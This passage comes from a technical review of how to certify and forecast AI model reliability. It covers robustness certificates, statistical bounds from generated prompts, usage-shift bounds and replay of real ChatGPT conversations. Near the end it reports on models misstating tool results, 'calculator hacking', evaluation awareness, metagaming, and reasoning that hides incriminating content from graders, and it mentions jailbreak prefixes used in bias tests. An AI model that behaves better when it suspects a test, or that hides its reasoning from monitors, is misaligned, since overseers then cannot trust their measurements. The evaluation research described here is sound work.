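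Altered features can stay within the 0.5 similarity limit and still lead to very different answers. The paper's formula gives the similarity needed to keep an image matched to the same caption from a fixed list. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.35 to the right caption and 0.20 to the runner-up, and the two captions have a similarity of 0.7 to each other. The altered features must then keep a similarity of at least 0.98 to the clean ones. An image with CLIP's average radius would have no certificate for this match. No such formula exists for a language model that reads the features and writes freely.

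### A direction described in words

None of these pixel regions covers changes such as photographing a cat from behind or giving a car another colour. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) describes such changes with a pair of phrases, for example "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". CLIP turns each phrase into an embedding, and the two embeddings span a plane. The method splits the image's embedding into a part inside this plane and a remainder, then rotates the first part towards "triangular" by an angle φ and leaves the remainder unchanged.

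CLIP classifies an image by picking the label whose embedding is most similar to that of the image. Along the rotation, the lead of one label over another is

A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where A, B and C follow from the embeddings. Solving for a lead of zero gives every angle at which two labels tie, and between neighbouring ties the label can't change. In one example the dish remains "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way and then becomes "samosa". The calculation is exact and needs no random samples.

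The method still needs a fixed list of labels, because every tie is between two labels on the list. It also certifies only that the model's label stays the same. Sometimes the label should switch, as when a cup grows so wide that it becomes a bowl, but the certificate has no true label to compare the model's label with.

It is harder to say whether the region occurs in use, because the method moves an embedding and never alters a picture. Yang and colleagues therefore add a margin for images that lie up to a distance δ from the calculated path. They chose a range of values for δ and did not measure how far real images lie from the path. All embeddings have length 1, so one label's score can never exceed another's by more than the distance between the two labels' embeddings, and nothing can be certified when δ is 1 or more. The paper's assumption requires δ to cover the distance between an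 image and a sentence that fits it, so certification is possible only if the two have a cosine similarity above 0.5.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on generated series of pictures that changed gradually, such as samosas going from triangular to round. They compared the share of each series over which the label held with the share estimated from a path described in words. For changes of texture in pictures of pets, the described path was off by 7.4 percentage points on average, against 18.1 for ExactLine, an older method that draws a straight line between the first and last picture. With real photographs, the described path did slightly worse than ExactLine on aircraft backgrounds (14.9 against 13.0 points) and on one test of style. CLIP itself helped to put those photographs in order, which makes the agreement less impressive. Yang and colleagues warn against reading their results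 as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or safety-critical use.

### The price per input, and a weighted sum

| Method | What stays the same | Region | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification (Ladner and colleagues) | Label from a fixed list | Each pixel value within 1/255 | Up to 100 seconds for a tiny transformer |
| Seferis and colleagues | Oracle's verdict on the answer | Small pixel changes | 2.8 seconds for 100 copies, 38 for 1,000 (four A100 processors) |
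| Delattre and colleagues | "Unsafe" verdict | Small pixel changes and a few tokens | About 500 seconds for 10,000 copies (one H100) |
| Xia and colleagues | Similarity of image features | Small pixel changes | 10,000 runs of the encoder |
| Yang and colleagues | Label from a fixed list | Path between two descriptions | One run of the image encoder and an equation per pair of labels |

Computing joint certificates for 1,000 inputs at 500 seconds each would take one processor almost six days. Delattre and colleagues also offer a version that takes 44 seconds per certificate but reduces the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55.

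The arithmetic for combining certificates is simple. Let cᵢ be 1 if the system's output for image i is correct and certified out to a radius r, and 0 otherwise, and let wᵢ be the image's share of use. If every demand is one of these images with a change of at most r, then

λ ≤ 1 − Σ wᵢcᵢ

apart from the small chance that a statistical certificate is wrong. None of these papers appears to have computed such a sum. Seferis and colleagues average over their harmful prompts equally, and Delattre and colleagues count memes picked for a rare kind of failure. In a wider safety benchmark of 1,680 samples, only 7.5% were of that kind.

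The bound would probably be too weak to be very useful, because every input without a certificate counts as a failure. In the joint experiment, 38% of the memes had a certificate for three extra tokens and an image change of 0.5, so one could claim only that the filter misses at most 62% of inputs like these. An assessor who can draw labelled images from actual use would learn more about ordinary failures by running the system on them. Certificates help when an attacker may tamper with the pixels, because random testing can't measure that threat.

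For estimating reliability in ordinary use, the vote count is more useful than the radius. If 99% of an image's noisy copies get the known correct answer, the error rate under that noise is 1%, which is the local error rate λᵢ that the cell-based sum requires. Computing the radius turns this average, which the sum could use, into a worst case. The assessor could also replace the Gaussian noise with the blur and lighting changes that real cameras produce, but the σΦ⁻¹(p) formula would no longer apply, because it holds only for Gaussian noise. For text, Seferis and colleagues call the choice of a distribution for "noisy prompts" an open problem.

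## Guarantees over a declared distribution of prompts

An assessor can declare a distribution of noisy prompts by writing a recipe, usually a short program, that generates prompts at random. The assessor then bounds the probability that the model fails on a prompt from that recipe. The recipe plays the role of the pixel region around an image, but the claim is weaker because it limits how often failures occur rather than ruling them out. A certificate that ruled out all failures would be of little use for language models, because someone can nearly always find a prompt that makes the model fail.

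### Questions built from a graph of facts

*Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) presents such recipes for questions about a text supplied with the prompt. Its system, LLMCert-C, starts from a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are things such as drugs and diseases and whose links are relations such as "treats". Each node has one or more names and a short description.

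For the medical graph PrimeKG, one recipe picks a drug that treats one disease and is unsafe for patients with another. It picks a question template at random, such as "Which drug treats disease B but is contraindicated for disease A?", fills in the names, and adds the descriptions of all three nodes and a list of possible answers. A harder version also adds a distractor, the description of a related node that doesn't help answer the question, and shuffles the texts. For Wikidata5m, a graph of general knowledge, the questions follow a chain of two to five nodes from a fixed starting point.

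The program builds each question and its answer from the graph, so checking the model's choice takes only a string comparison. This removes most of the oracle problem if the graph is correct and only one option fits. *Lumos* (2025), a later system for certifying language models, has a specification for the same kind of drug question that keeps any drug meeting both conditions out of the wrong options.

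LLMCert-C draws 250 prompts per recipe and computes a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact two-sided version of the binomial bound used in direct testing. Each of the two limits has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong. For 170 correct answers out of 250, the interval runs from about 62% to 74%. For 250 correct answers, it runs from 98.5% to 100%, so 250 prompts cannot certify a failure probability below 1.5%. Each certificate took 10 to 20 minutes. Lowering this limit to 0.1% would take almost 3,700 prompts without an error, or about 2.5 to 5 hours per recipe at the same speed.

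Chaudhary and colleagues wrote 9 recipes for PrimeKG and 50 for Wikidata5m. The ranges below are averages of the lower and upper limits over all recipes for a graph, and the fixed test is a set of 50 questions per recipe without distractors or shuffling. (All the models are now old.)

| Model | Wikidata5m, fixed test | Plain recipe | With distractors | PrimeKG, fixed test | Plain recipe | With distractors |
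|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 80–89% | 64–75% | 100% | 97–100% | 92–98% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 80–89% | 62–74% | 99% | 97–100% | 85–95% |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 63% | 54–66% | 33–45% | 98% | 93–98% | 75–85% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 61% | 50–63% | 33–45% | 97% | 91–97% | 84–92% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 38% | 30–41% | 22–33% | 48% | 43–56% | 39–52% |

The recipe matters a lot. On PrimeKG, Phi-3 scores slightly higher than Llama 11B on the fixed test but lower once the prompt contains distractors. Chaudhary and colleagues take the high fixed-test scores as a sign that benchmarks inflate performance, but this table doesn't show that the fixed test overstates performance on the task without distractors. In every row, the fixed-test score lies within the range for the plain recipe, and the lower figures come from adding distractors, which makes the task harder.

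The averaged ranges are also much wider than necessary for estimating an average. For Wikidata5m, each model gave 50 × 250 = 12,500 answers, enough to estimate GPT-4o's average success rate with distractors with a margin of about 0.8 percentage points instead of 6. Even that estimate would apply only to the 50 starting points, which the researchers chose because they have many links or many neighbours.

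A recipe adds to ordinary testing a supply of fresh questions that are independent by construction. A model may have seen a fixed benchmark during training, but it is unlikely to have seen most of the questions a large recipe can generate. A developer could still train on prompts from a published recipe. The bound for that recipe would remain correct, but the model might have improved much less on other prompts.

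### Comparing two answers for bias

Many requests have no single right answer. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids needing one by comparing a model's answers to prompts that differ only in the group they mention. Its system, LLMCert-B, puts the same random prefix in front of each prompt, and a bias detector checks whether the answers treat the groups differently. The prompts include 250 unfinished sentences about professions, which the model completes for a man and for a woman, and 48 statements of racial stereotypes.

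Each certificate uses 50 random prefixes, so the best possible result is a range of 92.9% to 100%. Many of the published averages are at or close to that result. Those models may almost never give biased answers under the recipe, or they may do so 5% of the time, because 50 draws are too few to distinguish the two cases.

The prefixes were random tokens, altered versions of known jailbreaks (texts designed to bypass a model's safety training), or jailbreaks with noise added to their embeddings. For the profession prompts, Mistral-7B's average range was 92% to 100% with random tokens and 22% to 42% with altered jailbreaks. Testing with one fixed jailbreak can miss such failures. GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.9% of the time with the original jailbreak, but its range with altered versions was 80% to 96%.

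The interval bounds how often the detector reports bias, which can differ from how often the model is biased. In a human study of the detector for the profession prompts, its results matched people's judgements in 76% of cases. If it also disagreed with people in 24% of cases here, a lower limit of 93% unbiased answers would guarantee only that people would find at least 93 − 24 = 69% of the answers unbiased. Refusals also count as unbiased, and Chaudhary and colleagues report that GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama often got good results by declining to answer.

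*Compared to What?* (2026) points out that tests of this kind attribute any difference between two answers to the change of group, although language models also respond to changes in wording that keep the meaning the same. It proposes paraphrases as a baseline. If the detector flagged 4% of pairs that differ only in wording and 6% of pairs that differ in gender, most of the 6% would have nothing to do with gender. This is probably a small problem for the profession prompts without a prefix, because every model passed at least 99% of the time. The jailbreaks may make answers more erratic, and LLMCert-B's baselines can't show how much of the difference is due to that.

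*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) extends the approach to agents that select a software tool for a task. Its main result is a one-sided 95% upper bound on the probability of success, calculated from 1,000 trials. Such a bound can show that an agent is bad, since a bound of 60% means that the agent fails at least 40% of the time under the recipe. But someone who wants to rely on the agent needs a lower bound, which the same trials could provide.

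### When there is no correct picture

A text-to-image model usually produces a different picture each time it is given the same description. Two different pictures of a white dog may be equally good, so no stored picture can serve as the correct answer. *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the distribution of pictures from a misspelt prompt with the distribution from the original. Zhao, who proposed cell-based assessment, co-wrote the paper.

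Their recipe makes random typing errors in, for example, 10% of a prompt's words by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters, or by hitting a neighbouring key. "White dog" can become "white daog". Some errors change the meaning, as when "a red ball" becomes "a red bell", so a misspelt prompt counts only if its CLIP embedding stays close enough to the original's. As with paraphrases, closeness doesn't prove that the meaning is the same. A prompt's robustness is then the probability that a random misspelling leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged.

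To check one misspelling, ProTIP generates a set of pictures from the original prompt and another from the misspelt one. It scores each picture by how well it matches the original prompt, using 100 times the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the picture and that prompt, with negative values set to zero. The misspelling counts as a failure if the pictures from the misspelt prompt score significantly lower in a one-sided statistical test.

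Generating pictures is slow, so ProTIP checks the results as they come in. It can stop early for efficacy, when the scores are already clearly lower, or for futility, when more pictures are unlikely to produce a significant difference. These checks need stricter thresholds than a single test, because testing the data five times at the usual 5% threshold raises a false alarm in well over 10% of cases where there is no difference.

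Counting misspellings raises the same issue. A Clopper-Pearson interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, and a tester who keeps sampling until the interval looks good enough loses the stated confidence. ProTIP uses adaptive concentration inequalities, which give bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once. It can therefore stop sampling as soon as the bounds show, with the required confidence, that robustness meets the target.

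However, the test is a poor substitute for the definition. It measures only how well the pictures match the prompt, so a model could pass even if a typing error changed every dog it drew from a poodle to a terrier. A model that is locally robust but not astute would also pass, such as one that draws cats when asked for dogs, with or without the error.

Using fewer pictures per prompt can also make the model look more robust. Suppose every misspelling lowers the average score by half a standard deviation. With 10 pictures per prompt, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects this drop only about 30% of the time, so the measured robustness is about 70%. With 100 pictures per prompt, the test detects it 97% of the time, and the measured robustness falls to 3%. To avoid this, the tester should decide in advance how large a drop matters and test for that.

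ProTIP relies on a single distribution of typing errors. The later measure by Wang and colleagues allows a set of distributions, but only for image classifiers.

### Formats, typing errors and a population bound

*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) uses how far the model was from giving a different answer, which the methods above ignore. The experiments cover three open models and classification tasks in which the first token of the output determines the answer. Some changes to the prompt affect its format, such as turning "Sentence 1:" into "Sentence [I]-". Others affect its text by adding typing errors, markup or invisible characters.

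The margin is the distance by which the correct answer leads its closest rival in the model's final layer. Random changes to the prompt shift this margin, and the average shift is often not zero. If the original margin is ρ and the shift has mean μ and standard deviation s, Chebyshev's inequality gives

probability of error ≤ s² / (ρ + μ)²

as long as ρ + μ is positive. For a margin of 5, an average shift of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the bound is 1/9, or 11%. Zhou and colleagues certify an example if its error probability is at most 10%, so this one just misses. The inequality holds for any distribution of shifts, which makes it very cautious. If the shifts followed a normal distribution, the actual error probability would be about 0.1%.

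Debiasing, which subtracts the expected shift from the model's output, would restore the margin to 5 and lower the bound to 4%. Linear regression on pairs of clean and altered prompts estimates the shift without using the correct answers. With Llama-3.1-8B on a task about consistent stories, format changes lowered accuracy by 20.9 percentage points. Debiasing recovered 16.9 of these points but lowered accuracy on clean prompts by 1.9 points. On a task about types of stereotype, however, debiasing against text changes lowered the same model's accuracy on clean prompts by 27.8 points.

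To get from single examples to a population, they draw m new examples and count the number s that can be certified. With confidence 1 − ψ, the probability of a correct answer to a random altered example is at least

(1 − φ) × ( s/m − √( ln(2/ψ) / 2m ) )

or zero if this is negative. Here φ is the error allowed per certified example, 10% in the experiments, and ψ is 5%. The formula counts every uncertified example as a complete failure, then subtracts an allowance for sampling error.

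| Model | Changes | Examples certified, before → after debiasing | Population bound, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Format | 7.9% → 17.4% | 0.4% → 8.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Format | 8.9% → 36.4% | 3.7% → 22.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Format | 9.4% → 55.7% | 2.0% → 37.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text | 20.7% → 29.5% | 9.2% → 15.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Text | 8.8% → 13.5% | 3.0% → 4.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Text | 32.4% → 63.8% | 19.0% → 42.8% |

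The table gives lower bounds on success, derived with Chebyshev's inequality and averaged over tasks. Most of the tasks have only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time, and all the averages are below that.

Much of the weakness comes from the small sample. Each task had 200 examples, and 30 of them (15%) were set aside for the population bound. With m = 30, the allowance for sampling error is 24.8 percentage points, so even if all 30 examples were certified, the bound would be only 0.9 × 75.2% = 68%. Direct testing gives a higher bound with the same examples. If the model correctly answers one random variant of each, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 90%, and with three wrong answers it is still 76%. For a single example, correct answers to 29 random variants would support the same 10% error limit with 95% confidence.

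The theorem behind the certificates also has problems with text. It calculates the error probability for uniformly distributed noise, then assumes that real noise is at most a fixed number of times more likely than uniform noise to fall in any set. A list of 200 formats breaks this assumption, because it allows only finitely many shifts, and a uniform distribution gives any finite set a probability of zero. The proof needs the assumption only for shifts that cause an error, so a weaker version might hold, but someone would have to check it. For linear classifiers, the paper also gives the mean of a uniform distribution as half the width of its interval, which is correct only if the interval starts at zero.

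In the experiments, altered versions of certified examples got nearly 100% accuracy, so the certificates seem to have been safe in practice. Zhou and colleagues concede that the certificates are conservative. Their explanation of why seemingly harmless changes do damage is probably more useful, since it led to a repair that takes little computation.

### From recipes to actual use

Combining several recipes into one claim about users takes the same weighted sum as before, with one extra row for everything the recipes leave out. Suppose an assessor has three recipes with upper bounds on the failure probability of 1%, 4% and 10%, and that these cover 50%, 30% and 10% of use:

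| Part of use | Share | Upper bound on failure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 50% | 1% | 0.5 points |
| Recipe B | 30% | 4% | 1.2 points |
| Recipe C | 10% | 10% | 1.0 points |
| Not covered | 10% | 100% | 10.0 points |

The tested part contributes at most 2.7 percentage points. The untested part contributes between 0 and 10, so the overall failure probability may be as high as 12.7%. More tests of the same recipes cannot bring this limit below 10%. The company with the billing assistant accepts at most 2.5%, so no test result could satisfy it unless the recipes covered more than 97.5% of its customers' use.

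So the assessor should usually write new recipes before refining old ones. Lowering recipe C's bound from 10% to 1% takes 0.9 points off the total, while adding a recipe that covers half of the untested use takes off 4.5 points, even if the new recipe's bound is 10%.

The confidence level also needs a correction. If each of the three bounds holds with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 15%. To be 95% sure of all three, the assessor can split the permitted 5% equally among them and compute each bound at 98.3% confidence. For recipe A, this raises the required number of failure-free tests from 299 to 408. The correction is safe even if the results are related, but it requires more tests per recipe as the number of recipes grows. With fifty recipes, each bound would need 99.9% confidence. Estimating the weighted total directly is more efficient, because errors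 in the separate estimates partly cancel out.

Even within the covered 90%, the bounds apply to prompts in the proportions that the recipe generates. LLMCert-C chooses the length of each Wikidata5m chain with equal probability, for instance, and real users might mostly ask the long questions. A bound carries over to them only if someone can limit the mismatch. If no prompt is more than r times as common among users as in the recipe, then

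λ(users) ≤ r × λ(recipe)

because each failing prompt counts at most r times as much. This is the same kind of assumption that Zhou and colleagues make about noise. If r is 5 for recipe A and 1 for the others, recipe A's contribution rises from 0.5 to 2.5 points and the overall limit from 12.7% to 14.7%.

For prompts that the recipe can't generate, r is infinite. The medical recipes in *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), the conference version of the work on LLMCert-C, generate a question from a fixed template, followed by shuffled database entries and a list of possible answers. The paper calls its prompts realistic, but a doctor is unlikely ever to send one like this, so the recipes, read strictly, cover almost none of a doctor's use. To apply the bound to doctors, an assessor has to argue that doctors' questions are no harder for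 the model than the generated ones, and the certificate provides no evidence for that. The 2024 version describes its Wikidata5m recipes as demonstrations and says that the system can use other distributions. An assessor could base those on records of real requests, which would also help to estimate the shares in the table.

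## Measuring failure on real usage, and how fast usage changes

A developer with records of real requests can test a new model on a random sample of them instead of using the recipes, because the sample already has requests and wordings in the right proportions. But the records describe past use, and hardly anyone outside the company can see them.

### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracked use of ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The sample contained 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing, and only a small share were about programming. On Claude.ai, coding accounted for 35% of use in February 2026, so a usage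 profile measured on one assistant may be badly wrong for another.

Language models sort the messages to protect privacy. Deming, one of the co-authors, writes in his newsletter forklightning that the team had gpt-5 label each message by topic, intent, whether it concerned work, and how satisfied the user seemed. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) includes similar prompts. One has the model judge whether the user's last message is likely to be part of a job, and gives "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. In Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, a model summarises each conversation, the system groups similar summaries without needing a list of categories, and analysts see descriptions of the groups instead of the transcripts.

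When nobody may read the conversations, researchers have to check the classifier on a separate set labelled by hand. A second paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports such a check. On 194 conversations, chance-corrected agreement between classifier and human labels was 0.82 for purpose (work, coursework or personal). For intent it was only 0.55, and just 35% of the conversations that the classifier labelled "expressing" belonged in that category.

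Labelling errors also make changes in use look smaller. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of personal conversations as non-personal and 5% of non-personal conversations as personal. If the true share of personal conversations rises from 35% to 50%, the measured share rises from 36.5% to 50%, an increase of 13.5 points instead of 15.

### How fast the shares move

Earlier editions of Anthropic's usage reports each drew on a seven-day sample. The *Economic Index June 2026 report* (Anthropic, 2026) samples continuously and can track usage by the hour. The share of use that is personal rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May,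 and two days later they had dropped sharply.

A test set collected on one weekday afternoon has the wrong mix of questions for the weekend. One collected over a full week in May represents weekend usage correctly but has far too few tax questions for mid-April.

Slower changes are harder to see in broad categories. Coding made up 36% of the sample in Anthropic's report of September 2025 and 35% in February 2026, but according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), it was moving from Claude.ai to automated workflows on the API, the interface through which other software calls the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai also fell from 24% of use to 19% within three months.

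### Replaying past conversations

Developers' usual safety tests are mostly debug tests. Figures in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, show how little such tests reveal about how often failures occur in ordinary use. On OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment in 21% of cases and disallowed sexual content in 6.7%. In ordinary ChatGPT use, the rates were 0.063% and 0.11%, so the ranking of the two failures was also reversed.

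Their alternative is to replay real conversations. They draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, cut each conversation off after that message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, then checks the reply for 20 kinds of failure, some involving disallowed content and others deceptive behaviour, such as inventing the result of a search. After release, they use the same grader to check the new model's replies to real users, so they can compare the failure rates before and after release.

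The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models released between August 2025 and March 2026, some 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. It excluded business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the results describe only the remaining users.

A weakness of replaying only one reply is that the earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model, and the user might have written something else to the new one. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

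### Forecasts and outcomes

The table gives failures per 100,000 replies for some of the categories. The forecast comes from replaying conversations that users had with GPT-5.2.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
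| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Sum over all 20 kinds | 1,206 | 1,222 | 1,444 |

The replay correctly predicted, for example, that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results three times as often as its predecessor. The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. It happened 21 times as often as forecast.

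Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because fabricated facts are about 70 times as common as extremist content in GPT-5.4's replies, and any forecast that gets such differences roughly right will have a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for the assumption that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Both were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The replay was hardly better than the GPT-5.2 rates at predicting the sum over all categories.

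The researchers had registered the hypothesis that replay would beat the old rates, but their test did not support it (p = 0.66). Replay had a smaller error than the old rates in eight of the eleven categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Across three releases, there were 13 comparable cases in which a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

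Williams and colleagues registered a first set of predictions on 6 March 2026. They improved the replay after GPT-5.4 came out and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so these were not quite forecasts made before release. They later corrected errors in their comparison figures, which weakened the evidence for the advantage over the challenging prompts (from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047).

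To find the source of the errors, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and usage were the same as in production, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay environment. Comparing this run with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations isolates the effect of changed usage. If the replay environment had matched production perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The main suspected cause of the mismatch is a difference between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software that serves ChatGPT, which OpenAI says it has since fixed.

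Agents are harder to replay, because an unreleased model must not delete real files or send real messages. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second language model simulates the response to each command. This simulator has access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only versions of network services. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model compared real sessions with simulated ones and mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, where guessing at random would give 50%.

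Outsiders can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. For the same GPT-5 models, forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. That is surprisingly good for such old conversations. But the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

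These rates cover only specific kinds of misbehaviour, not every answer that fails the user. "Fabricated facts", for instance, covers only statements that the model's own reasoning marks as untrue, so a wrong dose given by mistake would not count. The flags total 1,444, so at most 1.4% of replies had any of the 20 problems, but the share of replies that were wrong or useless could be far higher.

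### When the model can tell

Replay has another advantage over written tests, which models often recognise as tests (*evaluation awareness*). A model that behaves better under observation will fail more often in use than in testing. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness with GPT-5.2. One instance of the model read a finished session and judged whether it came from a test or real use. A separate monitor looked for metagaming (reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored) in the text the model writes before it answers.

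| Source of the session | Judged to be a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

Scheming here means secretly working against instructions, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the scoring. The 61.9% mostly reflects a single test, on sabotaging safety research, which supplied about 6,000 of the row's 10,000 sessions and had a rate of 96.5%. In seven of the other fourteen tests, the rate was below 5%. The recognition column has no such exceptions, because exam-style questions and requests for a file with a fixed name make almost every test easy to recognize.

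A model that recognises an alignment test can change the result, because it chooses whether to break a rule. Recognising a mathematics competition such as AIME need not affect its score, because it can't simply decide to get the answers right. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In an OpenAI experiment, special training cut the o3 model's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but the company warns that better recognition of tests may account for part of the drop. Awareness can also grow quickly during training. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports a rise from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of a model from one training run.

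The possible damage to an estimate is easy to calculate. Take an invented model that breaks a rule in 2% of cases when it believes the situation is real and in 0.2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 99% of test cases and 5% of real ones, the measured rate is

0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 2% = 0.22%

and the rate in use is

0.05 × 0.2% + 0.95 × 2% = 1.91%

or almost nine times as high. Neither more test cases of the same kind nor new category weights would close this gap. With replayed conversations, where suspicion is about as common as in real use, the two rates would nearly agree.

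Replay still depends on the grader, and for deceptive behaviour the grader reads the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be because misbehaviour is harder to detect.

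### How far a change in usage can move the result

Suppose an assessor knows the failure rate λᵢ in each category, and the shares of use then change from pᵢ to qᵢ. If the rates stay fixed, the failure probability changes by

λ′ − λ = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) λᵢ

Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so whatever some categories gain, others lose. The amount that moves is the *total variation distance*, TV = ½ Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|. The worst case is that all of it moves from the category with the lowest failure rate to the one with the highest. This gives

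|λ′ − λ| ≤ TV × (λ_max − λ_min)

If Claude usage is divided into personal conversations and everything else, the total variation distance (TV) for the weekend shift is about 15 percentage points. Nobody seems to have published failure rates for these two categories, but GPT-4o's failure rates on the two reading benchmarks, 9.1% and 44.8%, can stand in for them. These rates differ by 35.7 points, so the shift can change the overall failure rate by at most 0.15 × 35.7 = 5.4 points. With Sonnet 4.5's rates of 10% and 16%, the limit is 0.9 points.

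A company can also use the formula in reverse to decide when to reassess. In the invented billing example, the assistant fails in 0.95% of disputes about a double charge and 5% of disputes about a fee, and the overall rate is 1.76% against a limit of 2.5%. The gap between the categories is 4.05 points, so the profile can move by 0.74/4.05, or 18 points, before the rate can exceed the limit. If the company has to use an upper confidence bound of 2.2% instead of the 1.76%, the profile can move by only about 7 points, even if the gap is known exactly. The company can measure how far the profile has moved with a classifier that sorts incoming disputes, without grading any answers.

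Having many small categories inflates estimates of TV. Two samples of 1,000 conversations from the same profile, sorted into 100 equally common categories, will differ by about 18 points through chance alone, which would set off the billing company's alarm even though usage hadn't changed. With a million conversations in each sample, the chance difference shrinks to about half a point.

Broad categories have the opposite fault, because changes inside them cancel out. The coding share on Claude moved by one point between two reports. The share of the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19%, so TV between those dates was at least 5 points at the level of single tasks. This holds even if the ten tasks changed, because no ten tasks made up more than 19% on the later date. But this is only a minimum. The formula uses the full distance, and published summaries of usage rarely give enough detail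 to calculate it.

### New requests, new habits, new models

The formula leaves out any kind of request that did not exist when the assessor measured the failure rates. A new, untested type of dispute that made up 1% of the billing assistant's conversations could use up the 0.74 points available. Replay has the same limitation, because old conversations contain no requests for tools that the old model didn't have.

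The way people use a model can also change while the type of task stays the same. Anthropic found that people who write a blog post or article with Claude in chat or Cowork typically go through 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its coding agent, a session for the same kind of text typically has a single human prompt, so nobody corrects the draft along the way. A profile that only counts blog posts would not show this difference.

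A new model changes the failure rates themselves, and no formula limits by how much. GPT-5.4 tripled the rate of misstated tool results but cut needless requests for confirmation by more than half. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Smaller updates also matter. Zhao counts the system prompt, retrieval step, filters and routing between models as part of the version under assessment, and wants any material change to these, the users or the scoring to trigger a reassessment.

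When model and usage change together, the total change in the failure probability splits into two parts:

(new model on old use − old model on old use) + (new model on new use − new model on old use)

Replay estimates the first part before release, but it doesn't cover the second. The total variation formula bounds only the second part, and it requires the new model's failure rate in each category.

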